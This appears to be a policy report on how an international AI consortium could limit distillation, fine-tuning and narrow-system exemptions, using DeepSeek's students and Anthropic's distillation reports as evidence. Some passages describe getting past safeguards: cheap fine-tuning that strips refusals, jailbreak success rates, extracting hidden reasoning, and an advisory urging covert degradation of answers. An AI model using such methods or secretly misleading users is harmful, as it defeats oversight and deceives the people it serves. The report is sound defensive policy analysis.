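In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six models that it had distilled from its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The six students started as open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek therefore used both methods at once, fine-tuning other companies' published models on its own model's answers. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the process:

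1. DeepSeek collected a large set of questions, mostly in mathematics and programming.
2. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each reasoning question, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 that were correct and readable.
3. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation.
4. It fine-tuned each student on the whole set two or three times over.

The set contained 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. For a student with 32 billion parameters and three passes through the data, the usual rule of thumb gives:

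6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 4.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

The same calculation gives about 10²⁰ FLOP for the smallest student and 5 × 10²¹ for the largest. All six are below 10²² FLOP, the level at which training would need approval under MIRI's draft prohibition. At the speed MIRI assumes, 16 H100s could train the 32-billion-parameter student in two days, and MIRI's rules do not require a cluster of that size to be monitored.

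The work was also cheap. At DeepSeek's figure of $2 an hour for chip time, and with the chips running at 40 per cent of full speed, training the 32-billion-parameter student would cost about $3,400. DeepSeek puts the cost of creating the examples at $10,000.

The total is much larger if it includes the models the student depends on. DeepSeek spent 5,000 chip-hours creating the examples, or about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP if the chips ran at a tenth of full speed. Alibaba had trained the student's base model on about 18 trillion tokens, and Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

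| Work | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| Creating the examples | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 4.3 × 10²¹ |
| Training the student's base model | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the teacher | 4 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 × 10²⁴ |

The full total is about 3,000 times the compute used for fine-tuning. Recursive counting usually fails because developers lack records of the models their own models learned from, but a consortium would know the training compute of its own models. The rule would still be too blunt, because counting the teacher's compute would in effect ban all distillation from the consortium's largest models. If the teacher had used 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, every student would exceed a limit of 10²⁷, even a tiny one trained by a university on a hundred answers.

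### How much ability the students gained

DeepSeek tested the students on problems with answers that a computer can check. The table gives the percentage each model solved on a single attempt, with OpenAI's GPT-4o for comparison:

| Test | R1 (teacher) | 32B student | 7B student | 1.5B student | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8 | 72.6 | 55.5 | 28.9 | 9.3 |
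| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3 | 94.3 | 92.8 | 83.9 | 74.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.5 | 62.1 | 49.1 | 33.8 | 49.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9 | 57.2 | 37.6 | 16.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored 87 to 97 per cent as high as its teacher, R1. It did not learn all of that ability from R1, because the base model could already solve some of the problems.

A second experiment gives a fairer comparison. DeepSeek trained the same base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of on R1's answers. This version scored 47.0 on AIME, 55.0 on GPQA and 40.2 on LiveCodeBench. Distillation worked better for a model of this size. The distilled student closed 78 per cent of the gap between the reinforcement-learning version and R1 in competition mathematics, 66 per cent in programming and 43 per cent in science. If the run used the same batch size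 as R1's training, the model also had to generate more than 5 million attempts, about six times the number of examples in the distillation set.

The students fell furthest behind when they were small or the problems were hard. On the four-option multiple-choice science test, the smallest student scored only about nine points above chance. The choice of base model also mattered. The 70-billion-parameter student, built on Llama, scored slightly lower in competition mathematics than the 32-billion-parameter one.

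None of these tests resembles a long research project. Most of the training examples were single exchanges, which may limit R1's performance in longer conversations, according to the paper. DeepSeek removed training text that matched the test questions but concedes that paraphrased versions could have remained. The results are therefore good evidence that distillation transfers skill at short, checkable problems, but weak evidence that it would transfer the ability to automate AI research.

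The experiment may overstate how well outsiders could distill a consortium's models, because DeepSeek had R1's complete written reasoning, which a paying customer of a closed model may not see. But it may also understate this, because DeepSeek did not follow distillation with reinforcement learning, and it thinks that adding this step could have made the students substantially better.

DeepSeek also concludes that pushing past the frontier may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. If so, distillers would tend to stay behind the consortium. That would protect the consortium's lead, but a distilled model could still be dangerous if it were only slightly weaker than a very dangerous model it learned from.

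### What American companies reported in 2026

Most public evidence of distillation through paid access comes from the companies selling the access. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported attacks in February 2026, according to Lawfare, and one of those on Google involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese companies:

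| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Programming, tool use, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewriting politically sensitive answers |

Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies used resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Most requests would have looked harmless individually, but Anthropic noticed them because near-identical prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts.

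DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished response, which recreates some of what a developer hides by showing only the final answer. It also had Claude grade responses so that the grades could guide reinforcement learning. A ban on training with the consortium's answers would not cover the grading, because the student model learns from scores and may never be trained on the teacher's text.

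Anthropic traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A consortium should expect outsiders to start learning from each new model around the day it goes on sale.

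This is substantial evidence about who sent the requests, but weaker evidence about how much the answers helped. Anthropic has published its conclusions but not its logs. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth as many as the examples in its own distillation set. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with these companies and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports.

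### How much distillation explains

In April a White House memo made the broader accusation that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that abilities acquired this way may not last as American companies get better at detecting and countering distillation. Lawfare doubted that the government's plan would worry Chinese laboratories.

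In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. They said the six had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development.

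Part of the advisory's case against DeepSeek cannot be right as written. The agencies list Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, before these three models came out, so they could have contributed only to later versions of R1 and V3. The agencies may have better unpublished evidence, but this error is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

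In November Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, 2026). A former Alibaba engineer explained that distillation appeals to developers who are short of computing power because one expensive query can produce an example they use many times.

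Some of the data sets were small. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. DeepSeek's set was 75 times larger. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

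A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. When American officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. AsiaOne notes that distillation is not illegal, is common in other countries, and cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

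One experiment by DeepSeek supports the view that Chinese developers have ways to improve their models besides distillation. To rule out help from a reasoning model, DeepSeek chose a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model released in August 2024, a month before o1. After reinforcement learning, this model solved 22.3 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. Its score was still far below R1's 79.8 per cent.

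Nobody has published the experiment that would settle the dispute, which is to train the same leading model with and without the outputs of American models. If distillation is the main reason that rivals catch up, the consortium could extend its lead a great deal by closing off access to its models, but if it is one factor among several, outsiders would keep gaining even without access. The evidence is too weak for the consortium to assume that distillation is the main reason.

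### Legal tests for modified models

Four sets of rules show how legislators and treaty drafters have tried to decide when a modified or distilled model needs attention.

MIRI's draft prohibition applies its post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP to all further training of models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues explain that many of these models have published weights, so governments cannot stop people from using them but can still prevent large modifications. MIRI expects its list of approved techniques to include methods that existed before the agreement, presumably including distillation.

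Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If nobody can determine the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. A company whose modification exceeds the cutoff takes on a provider's duties for that modification but does not need permission to proceed.

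California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. The bill counted a fine-tuned version as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Below that level, the bill classed the version as a "derivative" and extended some of the original developer's duties to it. SB 53, the law California passed instead, has no separate fine-tuning threshold.

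The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it along the lines of SB 53, so the clause is more useful as an example for treaty drafters than as a guide to New York's current law.

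DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student would pass under all four tests, even if its teacher had been large enough for the American bills to cover:

| Rule | Threshold for the modified model | DeepSeek's 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Approval above 10²² FLOP, prohibited above 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| European Commission's guidelines | One third of the original's compute | 0.07 per cent |
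| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million | 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, about $3,400 |
| RAISE Act (June 2025 version) | $5 million | About $13,400, including the examples |

The European test would be the least suitable for a consortium because it becomes more lenient as the original model gets larger. If the consortium released a model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, an outsider could use 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to modify it before the test applied. That is more than Forethought's limit for an entirely new model.

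MIRI's cap is much lower, but it still allows large improvements. DeepSeek turned its base model into R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, with 198 hours of reinforcement learning on 512 chips. If the chips ran at 10 to 40 per cent of full speed, the run used between 3.6 × 10²² and 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a range that includes MIRI's cap. During the run, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

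The cap also depends on the prohibition stopping the development of stronger models. Under MIRI's draft, the strongest models available for modification or distillation would be the ones that existed when the agreement began. A consortium would keep building stronger ones. If it released them, modifying or distilling them with the same 10²³ FLOP could produce increasingly dangerous models.

A consortium could instead set a separate post-training limit for each model it released. Before the release, its staff would spend the permitted compute trying to give the model reserved abilities. If they succeeded, the consortium would lower the limit or withhold the weights. Testing an existing model would avoid some of the guesswork in forecasting a new model's abilities. But the result would hold only for the methods the staff knew, and people could ignore the limit on small clusters that nobody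 monitors.

### Withholding the weights

Keeping the parameters secret is the most effective defence against fine-tuning. It also preserves safeguards that run outside the model, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without them. In DeepSeek's own safety tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9 per cent of prompts designed to get around its training, but to only 4.3 per cent when a separate filter screened the conversation.

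Safeguards inside the model are also easy to attack, because fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to refuse. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per pass, or less than a minute on 16 H100s at the speed MIRI assumes. Any limit on post-training compute low enough to prevent this would also stop nearly all legitimate fine-tuning.

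This protection would make users dependent on the consortium. A hospital could not run the model on its own computers to keep patients' records private, and a country that fell out with the consortium could suddenly lose access. Outside researchers would find it harder to study how the models work or to check the consortium's safety claims.

A breach would be relatively easy to prove if inspectors could examine the suspect model. A stolen copy has the same parameters as the original, and a lightly fine-tuned copy has nearly the same ones, so the consortium could compare the two files without needing to know how anyone had obtained the model. But it would first have to find the copy, and a thief has no reason to release it publicly.

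### Limiting answers and volume

Withholding weights does not protect against distillation, so a consortium that sold access would also have to consider what customers receive and how much. It could hide the model's reasoning and return only short final answers. A student model would then learn less from each answer, but users would find it harder to check the model's work. A doctor, for example, needs to see the reasons for a diagnosis to decide whether to trust it. Distillers can also ask the model to reconstruct what the developer has hidden, as DeepSeek's requests to Claude show.

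Limits on volume are hard to set because distillation can require no more output than ordinary business use. DeepSeek's data set contained 4.3 billion tokens, which four AI agents writing 35 tokens per second would produce in a year. A limit low enough to prevent someone from collecting that much would also prevent a small business from running a few agents full time. A looser limit of 10,000 exchanges a month for each account would let 81 accounts collect, in one month, as many examples as DeepSeek's data set contained. The Shanghai researchers' 5,000 answers would fit within a single account's allowance.

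Account limits work only if the seller knows who its customers are. A consortium might do better at this than a company, because it could require each government to verify the customers in its country and make the country's good standing depend on their conduct. But Anthropic could treat any traffic from a Chinese laboratory as a violation, and the consortium could not do the same with many of its distillers, because they would be lawful customers in countries it had promised to serve.

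The September advisory also recommends that companies subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation. The agencies want companies to do this without telling the user (Hsiao, 2026, *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers to suspected Chinese*). They also report that distillers already use quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so careful distillers might discard the altered answers while honest customers relied on them.

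Even a good detector could flag more honest customers than distillers. Suppose a consortium has a million customers, 1,000 of them distillers, and its detector catches 95 per cent of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 950 distillers and 4,995 honest customers, so about five in six of the people who receive altered answers would have done nothing wrong. A private company might accept some angry customers, but an international body that secretly gave worse answers to a member country's engineers could lose the trust on which its monopoly depends. Openly suspending an account and allowing an appeal would be slower but much easier to defend.

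### Contract terms

OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic requires permission for similar uses. A consortium could adopt the same terms with little effect on most users. Outside developers would have more difficulty, because a consortium that builds general-purpose AI competes with nearly all of them. A company that used the consortium's model to write code, label photographs or test its own product might not know whether it had broken the terms.

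Contracts alone have not stopped distillation, but they can make it easier to punish. Account records can show that someone systematically collected a model's answers, but not how they used them. A company could say that it was evaluating the model or building a customer-service tool, and inspectors would need its training data to prove that it had trained a competing model.

A treaty could give them that right. MIRI's draft requires developers to hand over code and data for training runs above 10²² FLOP, but DeepSeek's student models would have fallen below that threshold. A consortium could require a declaration for any training run, whatever its size, that used more than, say, 1,000 of its models' answers. This would give honest developers an extra form to complete. A dishonest developer would not file one, but if account records suggested it had collected many answers, inspectors could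 ask for the missing declaration instead of having to prove the company's intent.

### Treating derived models as the consortium's own

The consortium could go further and claim authority over any model that outsiders train on its outputs or build from its weights. It could then apply the same restrictions to that model as to its own. Forethought's draft gives the project ownership of the models its own work produces, but it does not mention models that customers train.

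This rule is fairly clear for fine-tuned models, which physically contain the original, but it is harder to apply to distilled models. People publish AI-written text on web pages and in open-source software, so a developer could train on the consortium's outputs without knowing it. If training on any amount of that output gave the consortium a claim to a model, it could eventually claim most new models. Few companies would invest in a model that a competitor might take over, and many would avoid the consortium's products.

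A narrower rule could cover only models whose developers deliberately collected a large number of the consortium's outputs. That would protect developers who used the outputs by accident, but enforcing it would require evidence of intent. The rule would also need to cover models distilled from those models, since a company could distil a first model in one country and sell access to it in another.

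A distilled model's parameters provide little proof of distillation, because the student has its own parameters and may have a different design. Inspectors could compare the two models' answers for shared mistakes or unusual phrases, but both models might have learned those from the same public text. The consortium could plant rare, harmless patterns in its models' answers and later look for them in suspected students. Finding them would be stronger evidence, though distillers might remove the patterns by rewriting or filtering the answers. Account records combined with the developer's own data would still be the best proof.

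### Choosing which abilities to sell

These measures make distillation slower or riskier, but none can reliably prevent it. It is safest to assume that outsiders will eventually acquire some of the abilities of any model the consortium sells access to, and that they fully possess any model whose weights it publishes. Before offering general access to a model, the consortium should therefore ask whether it would accept an outsider having a somewhat weaker copy with the safeguards removed.

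The consortium could test whether selling access to a model would give away a reserved ability by distilling the model itself, using only the access that a customer would have. Suppose outsiders may not have a model that completes more than 40 per cent of a set of AI-research tasks. The consortium's model completes 70 per cent, and a student trained on a million of its answers completes 45 per cent. Selling general access would then let anyone who could collect a million answers train a model that exceeds the limit. If the student completed only 15 per cent, the consortium could sell access with more confidence, though it would have to repeat the test as distillation methods improved.

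For models that failed the test, the consortium could sell results instead of access. A medical researcher might submit a disease target and receive a list of candidate drugs, but could not ask the model about anything else. Outsiders would learn much less about the model's general abilities this way. But the consortium's staff would have to decide which projects to accept, and customers would have to reveal their plans to an organisation that might compete with them.

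Restricting sales would also weaken the bargain that Intelsat for AGI uses to keep other countries below the limit. If the most useful models are also the most dangerous to distil, the project would have to withhold them from the countries it most needs to satisfy, and offer those countries a larger share of the profits or some other benefit instead.

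## Exemptions for narrow systems, licensed runs and research

A boundary rules out some work that would worry almost nobody, such as training a very large model to read medical scans. A plan can exempt such work, license it case by case or bring it inside the consortium. Whichever it does, someone has to decide which projects qualify.

### What outsiders could still do

Hausenloy and colleagues say that narrow systems for medical imaging or fraud detection "would remain unaffected" by MAGIC. They argue that models below the frontier act under supervision and that people can largely control them. But their proposal includes no exemption for narrow systems. Their compute cap covers AI of any design, so a medical model above their suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal outside MAGIC. MAGIC might build such a model itself as part of its early scientific work.

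MIRI's draft treaty is a prohibition with no consortium, but it contains exemptions. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body make "carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its Director-General considers safe. Some carveouts could allow supervised runs above the strict limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and others could create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft also encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, if the research doesn't advance general abilities. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, and they would like it to exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers.

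Intelsat for AGI would license members' runs above 10²⁷ FLOP for any model, including a general-purpose assistant, as long as the model doesn't gain the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. Non-members can also get permission, but Forethought's draft treaty doesn't apply this condition to them.

| Plan | What outsiders may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Build narrow systems below the compute limit | Nobody, because there is no process for exemptions |
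| MIRI's draft (a prohibition) | Exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, or get easier approval below it, for work considered safe | The technical body, but the United States and China can each veto |
| Intelsat for AGI | Exceed 10²⁷ FLOP with approval and oversight | The project, apparently by simple majority |

Forethought does not list approving a run among the major decisions that need a two-thirds vote. The United States could therefore grant or refuse any licence with its own 52 per cent of the vote.

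### MIRI's list of approved techniques

MIRI's draft would also control how developers train. The technical body would keep an "AI Technique Whitelist", and any run above 10²² FLOP, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, could use only the techniques on it. Scher and colleagues define AI methods broadly, from a model's architecture to how its developer selects data and divides the work among chips. Prompting isn't covered because it doesn't change a model's parameters.

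A developer planning a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would go through these steps:

1. The developer's government reports the run before it starts and supplies the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP.
2. The technical body's staff examine the code and data under supervision, and can refuse the run if they don't get enough access.
3. The technical body agrees on small changes that the developer may make during training.
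4. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only listed techniques. Both must approve in writing before training begins, and either can demand changes.
5. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during and after training, and can test the finished model.

The list would also help inspectors detect illegal research. Scher and colleagues would treat a novel method in the code as evidence that someone had done restricted work. Inspectors would only have to notice that the method wasn't on the list, not judge how much it improved the model.

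The draft sets no criteria or deadline for adding a technique to the list, but its other articles suggest how one could be added. A researcher could ask the technical body's Research Controls division whether the work falls under the research restrictions. If it didn't, the researcher could try the method in runs below 10²² FLOP, which need no approval. The technical body could then add the method to the list unless the United States or China vetoed it. If a listed method later proved dangerous, the technical body could pause every run of that kind while it changed the list.

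Systems exempt from the compute limit would still have to use listed techniques. For a medical model above 10²⁴ FLOP, a better way of learning from scans might therefore have to wait, even though the treaty encourages medical research.

### A protein model above the limit

ESM3, a model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, shows how a pure compute limit can catch a narrow system. It designs proteins. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024) gives its training compute as 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model has 98 billion parameters, and its training data contained 771 billion unique tokens from 2.78 billion proteins. For a single pass through the data, the usual rule of thumb gives:

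6 × (9.8 × 10¹⁰) × (7.71 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP

The reported figure is about 2.4 times as high, which makes sense if the model saw most of the data more than once. ESM3 is therefore about 7 per cent above the limit that both MAGIC and MIRI suggest. MAGIC would reserve such a run for itself, and MIRI's draft would forbid it without an exemption. Intelsat for AGI would allow it, since ESM3 used less than 1/900 of that proposal's limit.

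EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* describes how researchers used the model to design a new green fluorescent protein, a type of glowing protein biologists use as a research tool. They tested 96 designs and found a dim one unlike any in nature. Starting from that design, they had the model generate another 96, and several were about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins. The best matched its closest known relative in only 58 per cent of its sequence.

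EvolutionaryScale could have kept ESM3 below 10²⁴ FLOP by training it for slightly less time, probably with little loss. Staying below that threshold would be harder for ESM3's successors, because EvolutionaryScale found that larger models solved harder design problems, and ESM3 was already about ten times larger than the team's previous model.

Lowering the limit would make this worse. An authority might cut the limit tenfold because developers had learned to train language models with a tenth of the compute. If protein models had not become more efficient at the same rate, the cut would ban protein work that had been legal the year before and had become no more dangerous.

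### Four ways to define "narrow"

An exemption for narrow models must define them by more than the purpose a developer declares. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that the company's general-purpose models designed proteins using reasoning and code. Laboratory tests found evidence that the designs bound to five targets. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the experiment doesn't show that general models can replace them. But it shows that a company could truthfully describe a general model as a protein-design tool.

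Narrow systems are easiest to define by their training data, because inspectors can examine it before the run. ESM3, for example, learned from proteins, not from web pages or computer programs. This test works less well for models that need language, since a medical assistant has to learn ordinary English as well as medicine. It can also exempt a model trained only on computer code, which would be a mistake because programming is a large part of AI research.

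A data test must cover every stage of training. OpenAI built GPT-4b micro, a specialised protein model, from a scaled-down version of a general one. An inspector who saw only the last stage would find mostly protein data and might miss what the model had learned earlier.

A second way to check that a system is narrow is to look at what it can output. ESM3 can output only symbols for the sequence, structure and function of proteins, so it cannot write a program or an email. A filter that blocks a general model's other answers provides much weaker assurance, because the developer can remove it. No model that writes text or code can pass this test, since either can express almost anything.

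Architecture is the least useful criterion. ESM3 is a transformer, like current language models, and it learned by filling in hidden parts of its data, a method borrowed from language processing. A rule that denied the exemption to transformers would therefore exclude ESM3. If the rule also exempted other architectures, it would encourage developers to use them to build general models.

Tested ability is the criterion closest to what matters, but it has the same timing problem as any test for general capability. It would work better as a check on a model that had already passed the other tests.

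| Test | ESM3 | GPT-4b micro | GPT-6 used for proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Narrow | General, if the original model's data counts | General |
| Outputs | Narrow | Depends on whether it can still write ordinary text | General |
| Architecture | No clear answer | No clear answer | No clear answer |
| Tested ability | Probably narrow | Needs testing | General |

The most practical rule would be to approve a training run based on its data and outputs, then test the finished model outside its field. If a model for medical scans was no better at programming than a general model that anyone could lawfully train, the exemption would not have given away any important capability. An exempt model might still need a licence for dangers within its own field, like the drug-design model in the hypothetical AI schedule.

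### Bringing outside projects inside

A consortium could also let outsiders do large runs on computers it controls. In a footnote, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that MAGIC might run a "compute bank", a central stock of computing power that outsiders would use remotely while its operators monitor how much they use and for what. They don't say whether users could exceed the limit or who would own the resulting models.

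The bank could be fairly small. With 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed, it could repeat ESM3's training in about three days, or more than 100 times a year. The operators could stop a run immediately and keep the finished model on their own machines, so they would not have to search for copies if it turned out to be too general. The bank would need its own site, because MAGIC's main computers would stay off the internet.

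Many companies would dislike this arrangement. A drug company would have to put its data and methods on machines belonging to an organisation that also plans to do medical research. Encryption might hide some of the data but would also make it harder for the operators to tell whether a run was narrow. A separate body could run the bank and share only its safety findings with the consortium's scientists.

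The consortium could give outsiders supervised access to its own models for work that needs a strong model but no new training run. AI companies already do this on a small scale. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how outside evaluators tested an OpenAI model for abilities relevant to biological misuse before its limited release in June 2026. OpenAI turned off its biological content filters so that the evaluators could probe further. It also reserves the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological abilities of its GPT-5.6 models for trusted users.

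The same tests show that access to a general model can partly replace a licence to train a narrow one. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and at protein design. A laboratory with supervised access might therefore not need its own large model. But it would depend on the consortium, which would have to watch for users collecting answers to train a competing model.

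### Commercial pressure on exemptions

Companies will try to fit profitable projects into whatever exemptions exist, much as Finke expects them to treat the conditions for relaxing a limit. Some will have sincere reasons to stretch an exemption, because general models trained on varied data outperform specialised ones in many fields, as EvolutionaryScale notes. A company with a medical exemption might reasonably want to add chemistry papers to its training data, then general science, and eventually most of the web.

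Scher and colleagues defend MIRI's proposal by arguing that requiring consensus between governments, which gives each a veto, protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it. This protection is weaker for exemptions, which the technical body can grant unless the United States or China objects. Both countries have large AI industries, and each might tolerate the other's exemptions in return for its own. A company seeking a licence under Intelsat for AGI would have an easier task because it would need to persuade only Washington.

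It would help if each exemption expired after two years. The company would then have to show again that its model was narrow, and the authority could stop renewing exemptions in a category that had grown too broad. Finke finds that fixed time limits are easy to verify and have good precedents in treaties, but warns that lobbyists can concentrate their efforts around an expiry date. Public lobbying over a renewal still seems better than letting an exemption widen unnoticed.

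### Whether licences favour large companies

Suppose the lawyers, inspections and delays for one licence cost $500,000. At MIRI's estimate of computing costs, that would raise the cost of a 10²⁴ FLOP run by 50 per cent, but the cost of a 10²⁷ FLOP run by only 0.05 per cent. Large companies could also spread the cost over many applications and learn what the inspectors want. Finke adds that some actors may work to keep restrictions in place even after safe development becomes possible. Under Intelsat for AGI, very large companies could own non-voting shares in the project, and would profit if it refused their smaller rivals.

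Belfield, writing about national regulation, makes a good case that smaller firms would never need a licence under a high limit, because only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, and they do them only once or twice a year. But Belfield's threshold would rise over time to keep the number of regulated models small. A consortium that lowered its limit as methods improved would bring more small developers into the licensing system every year.

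MIRI's presumption of approval suits those developers better. A hospital whose project fitted an approved category could expect permission without arguing its case from the beginning. The authority could also charge fees in proportion to compute and set a deadline for each decision, so that a small company wouldn't run out of money while it waited.

### Whether refusals would block safety research

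Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising safety research could make it less efficient, and that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress. In a footnote, they leave several fundamental problems to outsiders, including how models work internally and how to prove that a model will stay within set bounds. Much of this work needs no large training run. Researchers could also keep running existing models under the kind of prohibition that *The Closing Window* considers.

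The rules would hinder work on new training methods more. MIRI's exemption for safety evaluations covers tests of a model, but a safer way to train one would count as a new technique. Researchers could not use it above 10²² FLOP until the technical body had added it to the list, even if the only doubt was whether it worked at a larger scale. The authority could approve individual experiments before deciding on general use, and keep the resulting models in a compute bank. It would still have to refuse some experiments, because a method that makes models safer may also make them more capable.

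Outsiders who want to study problems that appear only in the strongest models would need the consortium's permission, and it might turn away researchers likely to embarrass it. The founders could reduce this risk by reserving perhaps 5 per cent of the consortium's computing time for outside safety research and letting an independent panel choose the projects. The consortium could require security checks and keep dangerous results confidential, but it could not reject a project because it disliked the question.
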